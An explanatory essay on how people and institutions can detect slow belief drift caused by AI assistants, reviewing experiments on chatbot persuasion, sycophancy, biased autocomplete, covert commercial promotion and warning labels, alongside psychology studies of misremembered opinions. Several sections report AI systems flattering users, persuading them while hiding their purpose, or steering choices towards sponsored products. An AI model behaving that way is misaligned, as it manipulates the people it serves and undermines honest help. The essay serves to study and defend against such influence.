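# How individuals and institutions can detect slow belief drift caused by AI interaction

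## What belief drift is and why it is hard to tell from learning

Belief drift is a gradual, mostly unnoticed change in what a person believes, how confident they are, or what they accept as evidence, when the evidence they have seen doesn't justify the change. If the evidence does justify it, the person has learned something. Both can happen to people who consult an AI system every day, and they can feel the same to the person changing. An assistant that is right ought to change people's minds, so a method for detecting drift has to check whether a change was justified as well as whether it happened.

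Suppose an epidemiologist uses an AI assistant every working day to summarise papers, check her statistics and talk through ideas. In January she gives a 50% probability to the hypothesis that a common food additive causes bowel disease. In July she gives it 80%. The assistant may have found several large studies she had missed and pointed out a real flaw in the best study against the hypothesis. Or she may have kept asking for supporting evidence, which the assistant kept supplying, and slowly come to accept small observational studies that she would have rejected in January. Her probabilities are the same in both cases, and she would probably explain the change the same way, by saying that she read a great deal and the evidence convinced her.

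Probability theory gives a way to state the difference. A move from 50% to 80% takes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. She can justify that only if everything she saw in those six months, taken together, was four times as likely to reach her if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A favourable study therefore counts for less if the assistant would have turned one up either way. Whether the hypothesis is true doesn't settle whether she learned or drifted, because she can drift into a true belief, and fairly gathered evidence that happens to be misleading can lead her to a false one.

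### Beliefs, confidence and standards of evidence

In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, the psychologists Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) define drift as a gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline, towards a state that a person would not typically reach alone. They trace it to a loop in which users ask questions shaped by their existing beliefs, hand over some of the mental effort, and receive answers fitted to them. Over many sessions, the range of questions narrows, and users can grow more confident without new information. Fluent and coherent answers add to this because people usually take fluency as a sign of competence. They offer the framework as a set of conjectures and report no experiment of their own.

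A person's beliefs, confidence threshold and standards of evidence can each change. The epidemiologist's belief changes when her rating goes from 50% to 80%. Her confidence threshold changes if she once wanted to be 90% sure before committing grant money and now commits it at 80%. Her standards of evidence change when she starts to count small observational studies. A change in standards is the hardest to see because it may not affect any rating until the next study arrives, and after that it affects all of them.

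Lopez-Lopez and colleagues use "drift" in a sense that can include learning, and they call it "not inherently harmful". They worry about drift that nobody observes, in which people become readier to act without becoming more reliable. Reserving the word for the unjustified part of a change, as in the definition at the start, makes it easier to state the practical problem of separating that part from the justified part.

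### Persuasion, sycophancy and unintended leanings

An assistant can move a user's beliefs because somebody wants it to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The first of their four experiments had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Participants in that experiment rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger, although ratings of the chatbot pooled over all four experiments slightly favoured the one arguing against. How good an argument seemed was therefore a poor guide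 to whether it led towards the truth.

Some change of this kind looks like learning. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which a chatbot tried to talk 2,193 US adults out of a conspiracy belief. The researchers removed possible causes of its success one at a time. The chatbot still reduced belief when participants knew its purpose was to change their minds, when its replies were half as long, and when a single message replaced the dialogue. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. People saw relevant counterevidence and became less sure of a false belief, which is what learning should look like. But the chatbots arguing for conspiracies also relied on apparent facts, which a person can rarely check mid-conversation.

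All these experiments measured change around one conversation. So did *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative dialogues with 1,035 participants, which recorded beliefs straight after the exchange but not later. Such results establish that an AI system can move beliefs, but not that small movements add up over months.

Sycophancy needs no persuader. It is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, and it arises partly because developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what it does to a user who reasons perfectly but does not know about it. The user has seen some data d₀, picks a hypothesis in proportion to how probable she finds it, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with an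 example d₁ that it draws from her hypothesis and not from the world. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have picked and the examples she might have received, her new belief in any hypothesis h equals her old one:

E[ p(h | d₀, d₁) ] = p(h | d₀)

Across many such users, then, beliefs get no closer to the truth, yet each user grows surer of her guess because she keeps receiving examples that fit it. The equation also implies that these examples arrive with exactly the frequencies she would expect from an honest source, so she will notice nothing odd unless she checks whether they follow her guesses.

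Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people with a short game in which players guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Among players who talked to an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random even sequences. The unmodified model also raised players' confidence about as much as a version told to be sycophantic. The experiment shows that the mechanism occurs in people, but the game took only about five minutes, so it doesn't show how large the effect is over the long run.

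*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated longer conversations of 100 rounds. Every simulated user began at 50%, like the epidemiologist. Each favourable fact multiplied the odds by 1.5, so a user who heard four more favourable facts than unfavourable ones went from 50% to about 84%. When the chatbot answered sycophantically in 80% of rounds, some users became nearly certain of the truth and others nearly certain of the falsehood. Both groups applied the rules of probability correctly, and the deluded users' only mistake was their assumption about how the chatbot chose what to tell them. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made false certainty rarer but did not eliminate it, because a chatbot can support a false belief by choosing which true facts to present. A simulation cannot show how often this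 happens to real people, but this one shows that careful reasoning is not a complete defence.

An assistant can also have leanings that nobody intended. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues note that models trained on much of the internet carry social biases, such as a tendency to repeat claims from race-based medicine, and that they still fabricate information. This influence does not depend on what the user already thinks.

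Where an observer should look for drift depends on its source. A common leaning in AI responses, or a campaign with a single aim, pushes many users the same way, so the average opinion of a research group would move. Sycophancy pushes people towards whatever they already favoured, so a group's members might move apart while its average stayed the same, and an organisation that tracked only averages could miss the change.

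### The Reflection principle

If the epidemiologist could foresee in January that she would be at 80% in July, should she move to 80% at once? The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle in 1984, called Reflection, under which she should. Write Cr₀(A) for her credence, or degree of belief, in a claim A today, and Cr₁(A) for her credence later. Reflection requires that

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = x) = x

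Her credence in A today, given that her credence tomorrow will be x, should be x. She treats her future self as an expert. Her credence today should therefore equal the average of her possible credences tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks she is equally likely to end at 80% or 20%, she should be at 50% now.

Van Fraassen supported the principle with an argument about betting. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will be 80% confident in the hypothesis in July, but that even then it would deserve only 50% confidence. Today she will sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the hypothesis is true, with the sale cancelled if she doesn't reach 80%. If she reaches 80% in July, she will pay 80 cents to buy the ticket back. A bookmaker who adds a side bet on whether she reaches 80% can guarantee that she loses 15 cents either way.

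The best-known counterexample is David Christensen's (1991). He imagined a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take it tomorrow can predict her future belief exactly. Under Reflection she should be 99% confident today, which is absurd, because the drug would produce the belief whether or not she could fly. Van Fraassen (1995) later likened most of his critics' examples to Ulysses, who knew beforehand that the sirens' song would make him lose his judgement for a while.

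A repair by Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, is the most useful version for thinking about assistants. A person must defer to her future self only if she is certain that she will update rationally and that the evidence she updates on will be true. If she is less than certain, she should subtract the amount by which she expects her future self to overshoot:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = x) = x − D

Here D is the expected gap between the future credence and what the future evidence will support. Briggs illustrates it with Persi, an eloquent magician who will report how a coin landed and leave his listener certain that he is right. The listener is 90% sure that Persi knows the result, and if he doesn't, his guess has a 50% chance of being right. Supposing now that Persi will convince her the coin landed heads, she should therefore be 95% confident that it did, so D is 0.05. Briggs replies to the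 betting argument that a person who expects to lose such bets is doubting herself, and that self-doubt is a lesser fault than incoherence.

Six months with an assistant can resemble the drug, the magician, or neither. If the epidemiologist knows that her assistant will strengthen whatever view she brings to it, a forecast that she will reach 80% carries no information about the additive, because she would reach 80% anyway. If the assistant is accurate and she weighs its evidence properly, D is zero and she should defer to her later self. Most real assistants probably fall in between. If she expects an overshoot of 20 points, she should treat a July rating of 80% as 60%. The formula is simple, but she has no obvious way to find D.

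### Why changed standards cannot certify themselves

In one of Briggs's examples, an agnostic is thinking of enrolling at the invented William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, and expects that studying there would make her a theist. Briggs allows that the university may ruin her standards for belief, correct standards that were poor to begin with, or do some of each. Whether she should defer to her future self depends on which of these is true.

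After graduation, she may look back and try to decide whether the university educated her or spoiled her. She will judge her conversion by the standards she acquired there, so it will look sound in either case, and her approval is no evidence either way. The epidemiologist is in the same position in July. If she rereads the small observational studies, they will pass, because she now thinks such studies should pass. Rereading can still catch a misread table or an arithmetic error, because her standards for those haven't changed, but it cannot catch the shift in the standards she applies to such studies.

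People can also find it hard to judge an assistant by using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 hard reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Each participant had only five conversations, and a working scientist knows more about her own field than these participants knew about their puzzles. But many of her questions will not have an answer for years, so her situation is closer to that of the group without feedback.

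Vigilance helps somewhat. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and kept estimating how sycophantic it was. Far fewer of them reached false certainty. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still reached it more often than users of an impartial chatbot did. The rate fell only when the flattery was frequent enough to be obvious.

In July, the epidemiologist lacks a fixed point of comparison, such as a dated note from January listing her rating, her reasons and the kinds of study she was then willing to count. Her memory is a poor substitute, because people often forget what they used to believe. Even the note would show only that her standards had changed, not whether the change was an improvement. She may have been too strict in January, and to find out she would need to know how claims based on small observational studies usually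 turn out.

A series of notes would be better than one. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) argues that harm from chatbots builds up over a conversation and that a check on the final message misses it. The paper is about mental health, and one of its proposals is to ask users after each short conversation how certain they feel and whether they would still consider counterevidence. A similar record could show whether the epidemiologist's certainty jumped in the week a large trial appeared or climbed steadily through months when nobody published anything.

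### What three defences would have to show

Any defence against belief drift has to catch unjustified changes of mind and leave justified ones alone. A rule that reversed every change would prevent all drift, but it would also prevent all learning. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, it would have restored the false beliefs that people gave up.

A tripwire is an observable condition, set in advance, that requires a person or organisation to stop and review. The epidemiologist might decide to consult a colleague whenever her rating moves 20 points and she cannot name the studies that moved it. This is much like the if-then rules that Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest for AI use. A tripwire works only if it goes off more often in cases of drift than in cases of learning, it goes off early enough to matter, and people stop when it does.

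A prediction log is a dated record of the probabilities a person assigns to stated claims. She re-estimates them periodically and scores them when the claims resolve. If she has learned, about 80% of the claims she rates at 80% should come true. The log works if she can see from it that her confidence has risen without any gain in accuracy before she acts on that confidence. Statistical tests can help distinguish this pattern from chance. The additive hypothesis may take a decade to resolve, so she would have to log claims that resolve sooner, such as the result of a trial due in the autumn, and hope that drift on the large question also affects the small ones.

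An outside-view audit is a review of beliefs or decisions by a person or system that took no part in the interaction that produced them. The reviewer starts from how similar cases turned out. For a researcher who evaluates studies with an AI assistant, the audit would count as working if reviewers who saw the studies but not her conversations disagreed with her mainly where later results proved her wrong. Such reviewers may be hard to find. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues warn that one user's lowered standards can spread through ordinary conversation to colleagues who never use the assistant, so a reviewer from the same laboratory may already share them.

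## Experiments in which people forgot what they used to believe

An experiment published in 1973 by the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman suggests that people often don't remember their old opinions independently of their new ones, which would make memory an unreliable way for the epidemiologist to check herself for drift. They asked American high-school students for their views on 30 social issues, including busing, the policy of transporting children to more distant schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later they phoned students and invited them to discuss busing in small groups. Each group had three students who had all favoured busing or all opposed it, and a fourth who was secretly working for the experimenters. The fourth student had prepared persuasive arguments against the other three's view and kept making those arguments during the discussion.

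After the discussion, students who had opposed busing were much more moderate, and most of those who had favoured it were opposed. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers as accurately as they could, and reminded them that the experimenters had those answers and would check. A control group recalled its answers accurately, but the students who had been through the discussion did not. On average, former supporters remembered having been against busing, and more strongly against it than former opponents remembered being.

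The students' recall shifted towards their new opinions. If they had only forgotten and guessed, both groups' answers should have moved towards the middle, but not past each other. The students also did not notice the change. None of them told the experimenters that the discussion had changed their position, and most said that it had broadened their awareness of the issues or supported what they already thought. The epidemiologist might well describe her six months with an assistant the same way.

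Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had found something similar in 1970 without using an opponent. They asked people to write essays against their own views, which was known to shift writers' opinions towards the essay when they felt they had freely chosen to write it. They then asked the writers what they had thought a week earlier. Those whose opinions had shifted substantially said they had held their new opinion all along.

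### Belief change after reading

Both of those experiments concerned attitudes, which include feelings about an issue. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) studied a factual belief, whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They recruited 128 undergraduates for one experiment and 117 for a second, all of whom had given a firm answer either way in a survey at the start of the semester. Six to eleven weeks later, each student read a one-sided text of about 1,900 words on the research, randomly assigned to agree or disagree with the student's belief. The students then rated their belief again and tried to circle the number they had chosen in the first survey.

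The ratings below run from 1, the firmest version of a student's original view, to 9, the firmest version of the opposite view.

| Students who read | Original rating | Rating after reading | Recalled original rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing text, first experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Opposing text, second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Agreeing text, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
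| Agreeing text, second experiment | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Among students who read the opposing text, the rating they recalled giving was about three-quarters of the way from their old belief to their new one. That figure is probably a little high, because Wolfe and Williams selected students with extreme first answers, and such people tend to give milder answers the second time whatever they read. Students who read the agreeing text also gave milder answers, and subtracting their movement lowers the figure to roughly two-thirds.

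This fraction matters for anyone who relies on memory to notice change. If recall moves a fraction w of the way towards the new belief, then

felt change = (1 − w) × actual change

If w is two-thirds, an epidemiologist who moves from 50% to 80% will remember starting at about 70% and think she has moved 10 points. A tripwire set at 20 points would not go off. Even if she moved from 50% to complete certainty, she would feel a change of only about 17 points. These numbers are only an illustration, because the students' scale was not a probability scale and the fraction is an average over many people, but a rule that depends on remembered change could easily fail in this way.

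Students who understood the text better were no better at remembering what they had believed before reading it. Wolfe and Williams tested how well the students recognised sentences from the text and, in the second experiment, how much of its evidence they could list. Neither measure predicted how accurately they recalled their old belief.

### Hindsight bias

People also misremember their predictions once they know how things turned out, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates, or reconstruct any they had forgotten, and to indicate which events they thought had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth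 reported in 1975 that the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had occurred, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

These students simply learned from the news that Nixon had met Mao, and this altered what they remembered of their earlier uncertainty, even though nobody had argued with them or misled them. Misremembering an old belief is therefore not a sign of drift. It can follow a justified change as easily as an unjustified one, and in both cases the person loses the information they would need to tell which had happened.

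Hindsight bias also makes people remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. Suppose the epidemiologist gives a 50% chance that a trial will find an effect, the trial finds one, and she later remembers having said 65%. If this happens repeatedly, she will come to believe that she and her assistant predicted results better than they did, and she may trust their next joint judgement more than their record justifies.

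### Choice blindness

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly changed people's answers to a questionnaire. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to conduct large-scale monitoring of e-mail and internet traffic to combat crime and terrorism. When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a lightly glued slip of paper stuck to the back and peeled off the page, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to agree strongly that it should be permitted.

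The experimenter then asked each participant to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and explain them. To rule out misreadings, the experimenter also summed up each answer in a question ("so you do agree that ..."). Participants caught 44% of the reversals of general principles and 50% of the reversals on current issues, counting those who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and many of them then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes before. Participants who noticed a reversal usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

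This failure is called choice blindness, and its rate varies considerably with the setting. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered participants' answers about issues that divided the two main coalitions, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. In Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports a detection rate of 40% in a first experiment with 56 people. None of the participants who named a presidential candidate at the start had switched by the end, so accepting a few false answers did not change their choice of candidate.

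*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* provides evidence against the idea that people in these experiments forget their opinions within minutes. Participants gave sympathy ratings, saw a falsified rating, and later tried to reproduce the original. The great majority gave a rating consistent with their first one, and those who had missed the falsification were as accurate as those who had noticed it. Participants could generally still recall their original answer, but many hadn't compared it with the one they were shown.

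Switching people's answers can sometimes change their memories, though. *Self-delivered misinformation* used the same trick on people's answers about what they remembered of an event. Participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, but when they accepted an alteration, their later answers tended to move towards it. The difference may depend on how firm the original memory was or how much people had said in defence of the false answer.

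### How memory rebuilds an old opinion

Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people usually reconstruct their old opinions rather than retrieve them, an explanation that fits the recall experiments well. They start with what they think now, because that comes to mind easily, and adjust it according to an informal theory about whether opinions of that kind tend to stay the same or change. They then report the result as a memory. Most people assume that their views on a social issue are fairly stable, so they adjust very little, and someone whose view has changed remembers her old view as much like her present one.

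Ross's account would explain why the control students in the busing experiment accurately recalled their earlier opinions. Their opinions hadn't changed, so they would have been right just by assuming that their opinions were stable. Researchers can distinguish memory from this assumption only in people whose opinions have changed.

Wolfe and Williams offer a second explanation, compatible with the first. After reading a long text, a person has its arguments fresh in mind, and these make it harder to recall the weaker impressions behind the original answer. In some cases there may be little to recall, because the person made up the first answer on the spot. If the epidemiologist had never put a number on the additive hypothesis in January, she would have to invent one when asked in July what her probability used to be.

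People can also infer their opinions from what they appear to have said. *Depolarizing American voters* describes studies in which Democrats and Republicans received false feedback that made their survey answers look more moderate than they were. They then saw themselves as more open to the rival candidate, at least for the moment. The paper interprets this as voters inferring their views from answers they believed were their own.

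### How far the findings reach

Most of these experiments were short. The choice-blindness studies took minutes, the busing experiment took a week or two, and the longest interval in Wolfe and Williams was eleven weeks. Field surveys suggest that people also misremember their former views over longer periods. Gregory Markus (1986) compared Americans' political opinions with their recollections of those opinions nine years later, and found the recollections biased towards the views they held by then. In an older study, Dakin and Tennant (1968) asked 59 people about the past twice, a year apart. Their accounts of former attitudes were less consistent than their accounts of personal facts, and consistency fell as the recall period grew longer.

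A more serious gap is that the experiments changed people's beliefs in a single sitting, whereas drift with an assistant would come from hundreds of small exchanges. Recall of the earlier belief could be worse after a change spread over six months, because there is no single moment of change that someone might remember, but none of these experiments tested that.

*When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses a failed attempt by Vaidis and colleagues to reproduce the effect Bem and McConnell relied on, in which people's attitudes change after they freely choose to write an essay. The failure casts doubt on whether such essays change opinions in the way psychologists had supposed. If they don't, the writers have no change to misremember. The failure doesn't affect the experiments that used group discussion or reading. Wolfe and Williams found nearly the same result twice, though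 the effect was weaker than in the busing study. The beliefs people recalled had moved most of the way to their new ones but did not overtake anyone else's.

The best reason for optimism is that people seem to keep better track of opinions that matter to them. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as a topic partly because few undergraduates have children or know the research, whereas a specialist should remember her position on a question she has worked on for years. Hall and colleagues found that people noticed reversals more often when their original rating was more extreme, which gives this idea some support. But reversing an extreme rating also moves it further, which makes the switch easier to spot, and participants still missed 31% of reversals at the very ends of the scale. People who said their moral opinions were generally strong did no better than anyone else, so the epidemiologist's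 feeling that she knows her own mind is a poor reason to expect her to notice a change.

### Why the baseline has to be in writing

Someone who says "I have not changed my mind" provides useful evidence only if people who haven't changed are more likely to say so than people who have. If both groups are equally likely to say it, the statement has a likelihood ratio of one and shouldn't change an observer's odds. In the busing experiment, none of the students said that the discussion had changed their position, although most of the original supporters had come to oppose busing. Experiments with biased AI writing assistants suggest that their users can be just as unaware of being influenced.

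People's reports that their beliefs have changed are not much more reliable than their reports that they haven't. Wolfe and Williams point to research on polarisation in which people read arguments on both sides of a controversy. When asked whether their attitudes had changed, many participants said they had become more extreme, but comparisons of ratings taken before and after mostly failed to confirm this.

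The remedy is for people to write down their beliefs before the influence begins, in a dated note like the one the epidemiologist needed from January. She would probably need to take the most care in recording her standards of evidence, because people rarely state such standards aloud and so have even less to remember later. A prediction log can record beliefs about many claims at once.

Because of choice blindness, the note should also be protected from unnoticed changes. If the epidemiologist lets her assistant tidy and summarise her files, it might soften the January note to match what she has been saying since. She may then read the new version as her own and find reasons for it. She should keep the original where the assistant cannot edit it, or leave a copy with a colleague.

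## Biased writing assistants and the mixed evidence on warnings

A written baseline lets researchers compare how much an AI system has changed people's views with how much they think it has. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, made that comparison for autocomplete, the feature that offers to finish a user's sentence. In two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote about public issues, many with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Users' attitudes moved towards that side, most users didn't notice, and warnings about the bias made no difference. But other researchers have found that a short warning can halve the effect of a persuasive chatbot.

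Users might protect themselves by noticing an assistant's bias, noticing that their own views have moved, or correcting for the influence. They can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Correcting by the right amount is the hardest, because they have to undo only the unjustified part of a change.

### The autocomplete experiments

The work began with an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people whose assistant favoured one answer were twice as likely to write in agreement with it as people who wrote alone. They were also significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

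Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the suggestions worked only by giving people new arguments. In their first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases in favour of testing, which writers could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. A survey afterwards mixed questions about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't account for the whole shift.

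In the second experiment, researchers recorded the baseline attitudes of 1,097 participants weeks before the writing task, then assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. An assistant built on GPT-4 leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. Participants who used it moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group did not.

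Most of the people who saw biased suggestions described the assistant as reasonable and balanced. Most also completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments, even though their views had changed.

Roughly 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. This evidence is weaker than the rest because participants chose whether to accept suggestions. But those who declined them were probably already less sympathetic to the assistant's position, which would make the shift look smaller than it was. If the epidemiologist lets an assistant propose sentences for a review article and rejects every one, her opinion may still move toward the position they favor.

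In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The later message resembles a notice that a company might send users after discovering a bias in its product.

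Williams-Ceci offers several possible reasons for the shift. Writers may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it, as voters seem to do when they see falsified survey answers. Or the arguments they have just encountered may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also measured only short-term effects, so they do not show whether such shifts last or add up over weeks of use.

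### How often people notice a biased source

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* that many people can spot a biased chatbot, but that doing so may not protect them. They gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot built on GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased. In one task, participants asked it about obscure policies. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, and discussed their plans with the chatbot. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

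Of the participants who had a biased chatbot, 54% later said it was likely or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between these participants and those who missed the bias. But the comparison involved fewer than 200 people with a biased chatbot, and Fisher and colleagues say it may have been too small to detect a difference. Who noticed the bias was also not random. A heavily slanted conversation is probably both easier to recognise and more persuasive, which could hide a real benefit of recognising it.

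The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in which considerations they emphasised. The conservative version, for instance, talked more about security. A user who looked only for manipulative language or false claims might have found little wrong. The neutral chatbot changed opinions too. It moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on the policies that liberals usually support, so a change in opinion alone does not show that an assistant is biased.

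A larger study of shopping shows more clearly when people become suspicious. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Afterwards, 399 participants reported that they had noticed some bias or promotion. That total combines five groups that had very different experiences:

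| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants | Noticed bias or promotion | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 402 | 47 (12%) | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 403 | 43 (11%) | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 404 | 90 (22%) | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 160 (40%) | 55.5% |
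| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 403 | 59 (15%) | 40.7% |

Of the 399 participants who noticed something, 160 were in the warned group. Only 239 of the 1,612 participants who had no warning, or about 15%, noticed anything. Those who noticed the unlabelled persuasion were usually right about which books were favoured, since 80% of the books they named were sponsored. In the search group, the figure was 24%, little better than guessing. Most people who missed the persuasion never became suspicious.

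The warning and labels increased the share who noticed from 22% to 40%. They lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 15 points, but even that would remove little more than a third of the effect, because unlabelled persuasion had raised sponsored choices 41 points above the 20% expected by chance.

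Participants could also trade their book for a dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and why, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion, including the one that had seen labels all along. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people read the labels without connecting them to how the chatbot was talking. Participants chose sponsored books most often when the chatbot had raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly, and a label on the sponsored book doesn't reveal either practice.

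### Warnings that reduced persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had far more success with a warning. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The first covered housing policy and the second covered 15 other political topics, such as whether the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties. Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

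Participants who saw a warning changed their attitudes 48.1% less than those who did not (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The reduction averaged about two points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave no detectable extra protection.

The percentage may understate how much persuasion the warning prevented. The chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, so part of the change among unwarned participants was probably extreme answers softening when the question was repeated, as in Wolfe and Williams's experiments, and no warning could have prevented that softening.

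Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a reduction of similar size in Britain. Their chatbot argued for one of 60 policies in conversations with 1,500 adults. Without disclosure, it moved them by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying it as AI did not reduce the shift, which was 13.1 points. Participants who saw the label and also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the direction to hide its purpose, moved by 6.3 points. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label alone gave them almost no new information.

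General knowledge about AI may protect people too, although the evidence is thinner. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 274 people either watch a video on the history of AI or play a game as a language model in training. Participants then met a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The chatbot's odds of success were 42% lower with people who had played the game, but the confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about two-thirds. In Fisher and colleagues' study, people who said they knew more about AI than average moved less in a few of the comparisons, but they might have differed from other participants in many ways besides their knowledge.

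These studies tested warnings or training before a single encounter. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it, and someone who consults an assistant every day would soon have seen it hundreds of times.

### Why the results conflict

The wording of a warning matters. The British experiment shows that learning about a chatbot's purpose can help when learning that it is an AI does not. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) compared warnings about bias among 2,144 Americans who discussed an economic misconception with a chatbot. Warnings that the chatbot leaned against the participant's own party reduced its influence significantly more than an even-handed notice that AI systems may still have biases.

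Wording might therefore explain part of why the autocomplete warnings failed, if they mentioned bias but gave people no sense that anyone was trying to persuade them. It explains the shopping result less easily, because those participants learned in advance that the chatbot would promote certain products, and more than half still chose one of them.

Timing looks like a weaker explanation. Williams-Ceci conjectures that people may need a warning at the moment a biased suggestion appears. Her team tested warnings before and after the writing task, and both failed. But Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though it came before the conversation, and the "Sponsored" labels, which stayed visible while people shopped, had little effect.

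Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes. That difference cannot explain the conflict with the autocomplete experiments, because the death penalty and fracking are also political issues. Warnings have also had some effect on economic beliefs and, in an experiment described below, on mock medical diagnoses. But the chatbots in the *Just the Facts* experiments still talked people out of conspiracy beliefs when participants knew this was the aim. The kind of belief may matter, but these studies differ in too many other ways to show how much.

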